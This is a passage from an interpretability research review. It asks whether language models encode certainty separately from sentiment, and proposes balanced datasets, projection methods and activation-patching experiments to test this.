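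Cleaning the direction afterwards is a poor substitute for balanced data. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) computed a direction from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, then removed from it the ten main axes of variation in neutral passages. This reduces the influence of variation common to all text, but it would not remove a link between confidence and praise, because that link appears mostly in text that evaluates something. Khan and colleagues caution that such cleaning may also discard information about sentiment.

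### Crossing certainty with sentiment

The simplest balanced dataset combines each level of certainty with each sentiment:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | The film is surely excellent. | The film is surely dreadful. |
| Uncertain | The film is perhaps excellent. | The film is perhaps dreadful. |

Researchers would record the activation at the full stop, after the model has read the certainty word and the sentiment word. For each sentiment word, they would subtract the "perhaps" activation from the "surely" activation, then average the two differences to get a certainty direction. For each certainty word, they would subtract the "dreadful" activation from the "excellent" activation, then average to get a sentiment direction.

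Both columns are necessary because a hedge also weakens the evaluation. "Perhaps excellent" is fainter praise than "surely excellent". If "perhaps" halves a sentence's position along s, the difference between "surely" and "perhaps" is 2c + 0.5s in the positive column and 2c − 0.5s in the negative one. A researcher who used only positive reviews would then find a cosine of 0.24 between certainty and sentiment, even though every example had the same sentiment. Averaging the two differences removes this overlap, and subtracting one from the other shows how much the hedge changes the evaluation.

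Averaging does not remove intensity. "Surely" strengthens both praise and condemnation, so its effect on strength of feeling would be the same in both columns and would remain in the certainty direction. Steering sentiment can also change intensity. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards more pleasant language, the intensity of its text rose by 0.49 on a five-point scale, and steering towards unpleasant language raised it by 0.22. Steering along their intensity axis hardly changed how pleasant the text was.

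Researchers could vary intensity separately, for example by adding mild adjectives such as "decent" and "weak". The design would then have eight cells, and they could compare "surely decent" with "perhaps excellent". They could also compute a direction from factual sentences, such as "The film is surely two hours long" and "The film is perhaps two hours long". If that direction also separates certain from uncertain reviews, strength of feeling is unlikely to explain the separation.

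The dataset should also vary the certainty words, using "definitely", "possibly" and others, because "surely" can be a plea for agreement. Some of these words should be held back for testing. When hedges add words, sentence length can also be confounded with certainty. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* handles length by computing a direction for it and using only layers where the cosine between the length and sentiment directions is below 0.15.

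If the two directions still overlap in balanced data, researchers can test the part of certainty that sentiment does not share:

c′ = c − (c · s)s

Both c and s have length 1. Steering along c′ should change how certain the model's answers sound but not how favourable they are. Tak and colleagues used a more general version of this formula to remove from one direction everything it shares with several others. Their data would suit a related test, since the people who described the 6,800 events rated how pleasant and how predictable each one was. Kumaran compared steering along the separate parts of two confidence directions with steering along the direction midway between them. The same comparison for certainty and sentiment would show whether the shared part has effects of its own.

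### A patching experiment

Researchers could adapt the design of Keeman (2026), *Whether, Not Which*, to find the components. Keeman asked whether models use separate processes to detect that a text is emotional and to identify the emotion. The study used 80 descriptions that contain emotion words and 96 short scenes that do not. One scene conveys grief through a table set for two, an untouched plate and an urn. In six models, probes distinguished these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly in early layers, and were slightly less accurate at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed.

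Keeman then copied activations from descriptions with emotion words into runs on the scenes. At the best layers, this succeeded for up to seven of the eight pairs in which both texts had the same emotion, and for all 17 pairs in which the emotions differed. Keeman concludes that the copied activations carry a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then identifies the specific emotion from the scene.

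That conclusion conflicts with the paper's measure of success, under which a patch succeeds if it shifts the model's answer towards the emotion of the source text. For example, a patch from an angry text into a scene of grief succeeds if it makes "rage" more likely, which would mean it transfers the specific emotion. Scoring the emotions of both texts would resolve the ambiguity.

The ablation results are also inconclusive. Removing one attention layer from a small Llama model lowered its accuracy at naming the emotion by 52.5% on texts with emotion words and by 91.7% on texts without them. These figures don't show whether the model could still detect that a text was emotional.

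An adapted experiment could avoid both problems by asking two questions about each review. For example, the researchers would take activations from "The film is surely dreadful", copy them into the run on "The film is perhaps excellent", and ask in separate runs whether the reviewer is sure and whether the reviewer liked the film. Patching one head at a time would give one of four results:

| What the head carries | "Is the reviewer sure?" | "Did the reviewer like the film?" |
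|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | Changes from no to yes | Stays yes |
| Sentiment only | Stays no | Changes from yes to no |
| Both | Changes from no to yes | Changes from yes to no |
| Neither | Stays no | Stays yes |

A patch that only made "yes" more likely would give the same result as the first row. Repeating the test with the two sentences swapped would reveal this, because making "yes" more likely would then change the answer about liking the film. After patching has identified the heads for each property, removing each set separately and asking both questions again would test for the double dissociation.

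### Output certainty and certainty in the text

The case for separate circuits is strongest for output certainty. After "This movie is", the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues described would bring the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" closer together without favouring either word. A sentiment circuit has to favour one of them, so the two mechanisms do different things.

This argument applies only to how concentrated the next-token probabilities are. A model's decision to answer or abstain may involve other components. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* derives the direction that changes this decision by contrasting cases where the model's confidence in its best answer was far above its confidence in abstaining with cases where it was only slightly above. That direction could also include a preference for answering, so it would need its own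 comparison with sentiment.

The main argument that certainty in the text is separate from sentiment is that a sentence can contain a hedge without praising or blaming anything, as in "The train may leave at nine". But Tigges and colleagues found that "doubt" and "uncertain" start out on the negative side of the sentiment direction, and the direction for economic uncertainty may partly reflect bad news. Both overlaps could come from the choice of words and topics, so they are better evidence of unbalanced data than of shared components.

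### Certainty in wording

Researchers found the features that control hedging in Qwen3-4B using stories about where a pencil is, and Ji and colleagues found their direction for hedged wording using trivia questions. Neither the stories nor the questions contain much praise or criticism, so ordinary sentiment is unlikely to explain how the researchers found these signals.

Refusals may link certainty and sentiment. Ji and colleagues' direction largely contrasts refusing with answering. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, words typical of refusals, such as "can't" and "sorry", were lower on the pleasantness axis than "Yes" and "Here". Steering Llama towards unpleasantness raised its refusal rate on one set of prompts from 8% to 55%, but the effect was less consistent on two other sets.

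Sun and colleagues attribute this largely to the words themselves. When they held the scores of 21 words typical of refusing or complying at their initial values, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while doing the same with 21 random words had no effect. Sentiment could therefore change how often a model declines to answer even if no component represents both sentiment and doubt. But most of these refusals were of requests that were harmful or looked harmful, and Sun and colleagues list hedging among the behaviours still to be tested.

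### Reported confidence and the chance of being correct

The clearest evidence against separation concerns reported confidence. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents whether the model is on course to succeed. They used 300 artificial conversations in which the model rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 from the user. To find the direction, they took the first paragraph the model wrote after discovering the criterion, and subtracted the average activation before the point where the paragraph met the criterion from the average after it.

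The resulting direction raises the probability of encouraging words, including Chinese expressions for "go further" and "bonus points". It also tracks confidence. When Qwen was asked whether its answer to a competition problem was correct, activations just before its reply distinguished confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75. Steering along the direction made Qwen say "yes" more often and backtrack less. When Qwen was asked whether the answer was incorrect, the same steering made it say "yes" less often, so the direction does not simply raise the probability of that word.

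The activations after the criterion always come from later in the paragraph than those before it, so the direction may partly reflect position in the text. This could inflate its accuracy on new paragraphs of the same kind, but it would not easily explain the steering results.

Other experiments link the direction to preference. After Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to prefer a particular word from a list, that word scored highest along the direction in 36% of trials, up from 21%. When copies trained this way had to use their preferred word in the names of functions and variables, they wrote code with fewer explanatory comments, as they did under steering towards higher value. Berg and Kaiser describe similar work by Han and colleagues, in which directions derived from rewarded and punished behaviour aligned with positive and negative emotions and affected backtracking.

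These results suggest that a model's confidence in its own answer overlaps with approval, but not necessarily with sentiment about films or restaurants. After the preference training, the preferred word did not gain value in the same way when it appeared in the user's message, and steering the activations at an option in that message did not make Qwen choose it more often. If the direction represented how good the word itself is, it should have worked in the user's message as well as in the model's own answer. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action.

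The same direction is also related to the chance of being correct. It gave higher scores to working code than to code with shuffled lines or obscured variable names, but was less good at distinguishing working code from code with subtle bugs. One reason to think certainty and sentiment are separate is that most correctness probes use factual questions, where they can succeed by detecting difficulty and would gain little from sentiment. But reported confidence and the chance of being correct both concern success, which is a good outcome, so some overlap with approval may follow from how researchers define them.

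Researchers could separate certainty from expected success by waiting until a model has found a clear error in its answer, then asking how sure it is that the answer is wrong. A direction for certainty should then take a high value, and a direction for expected success should take a low one.
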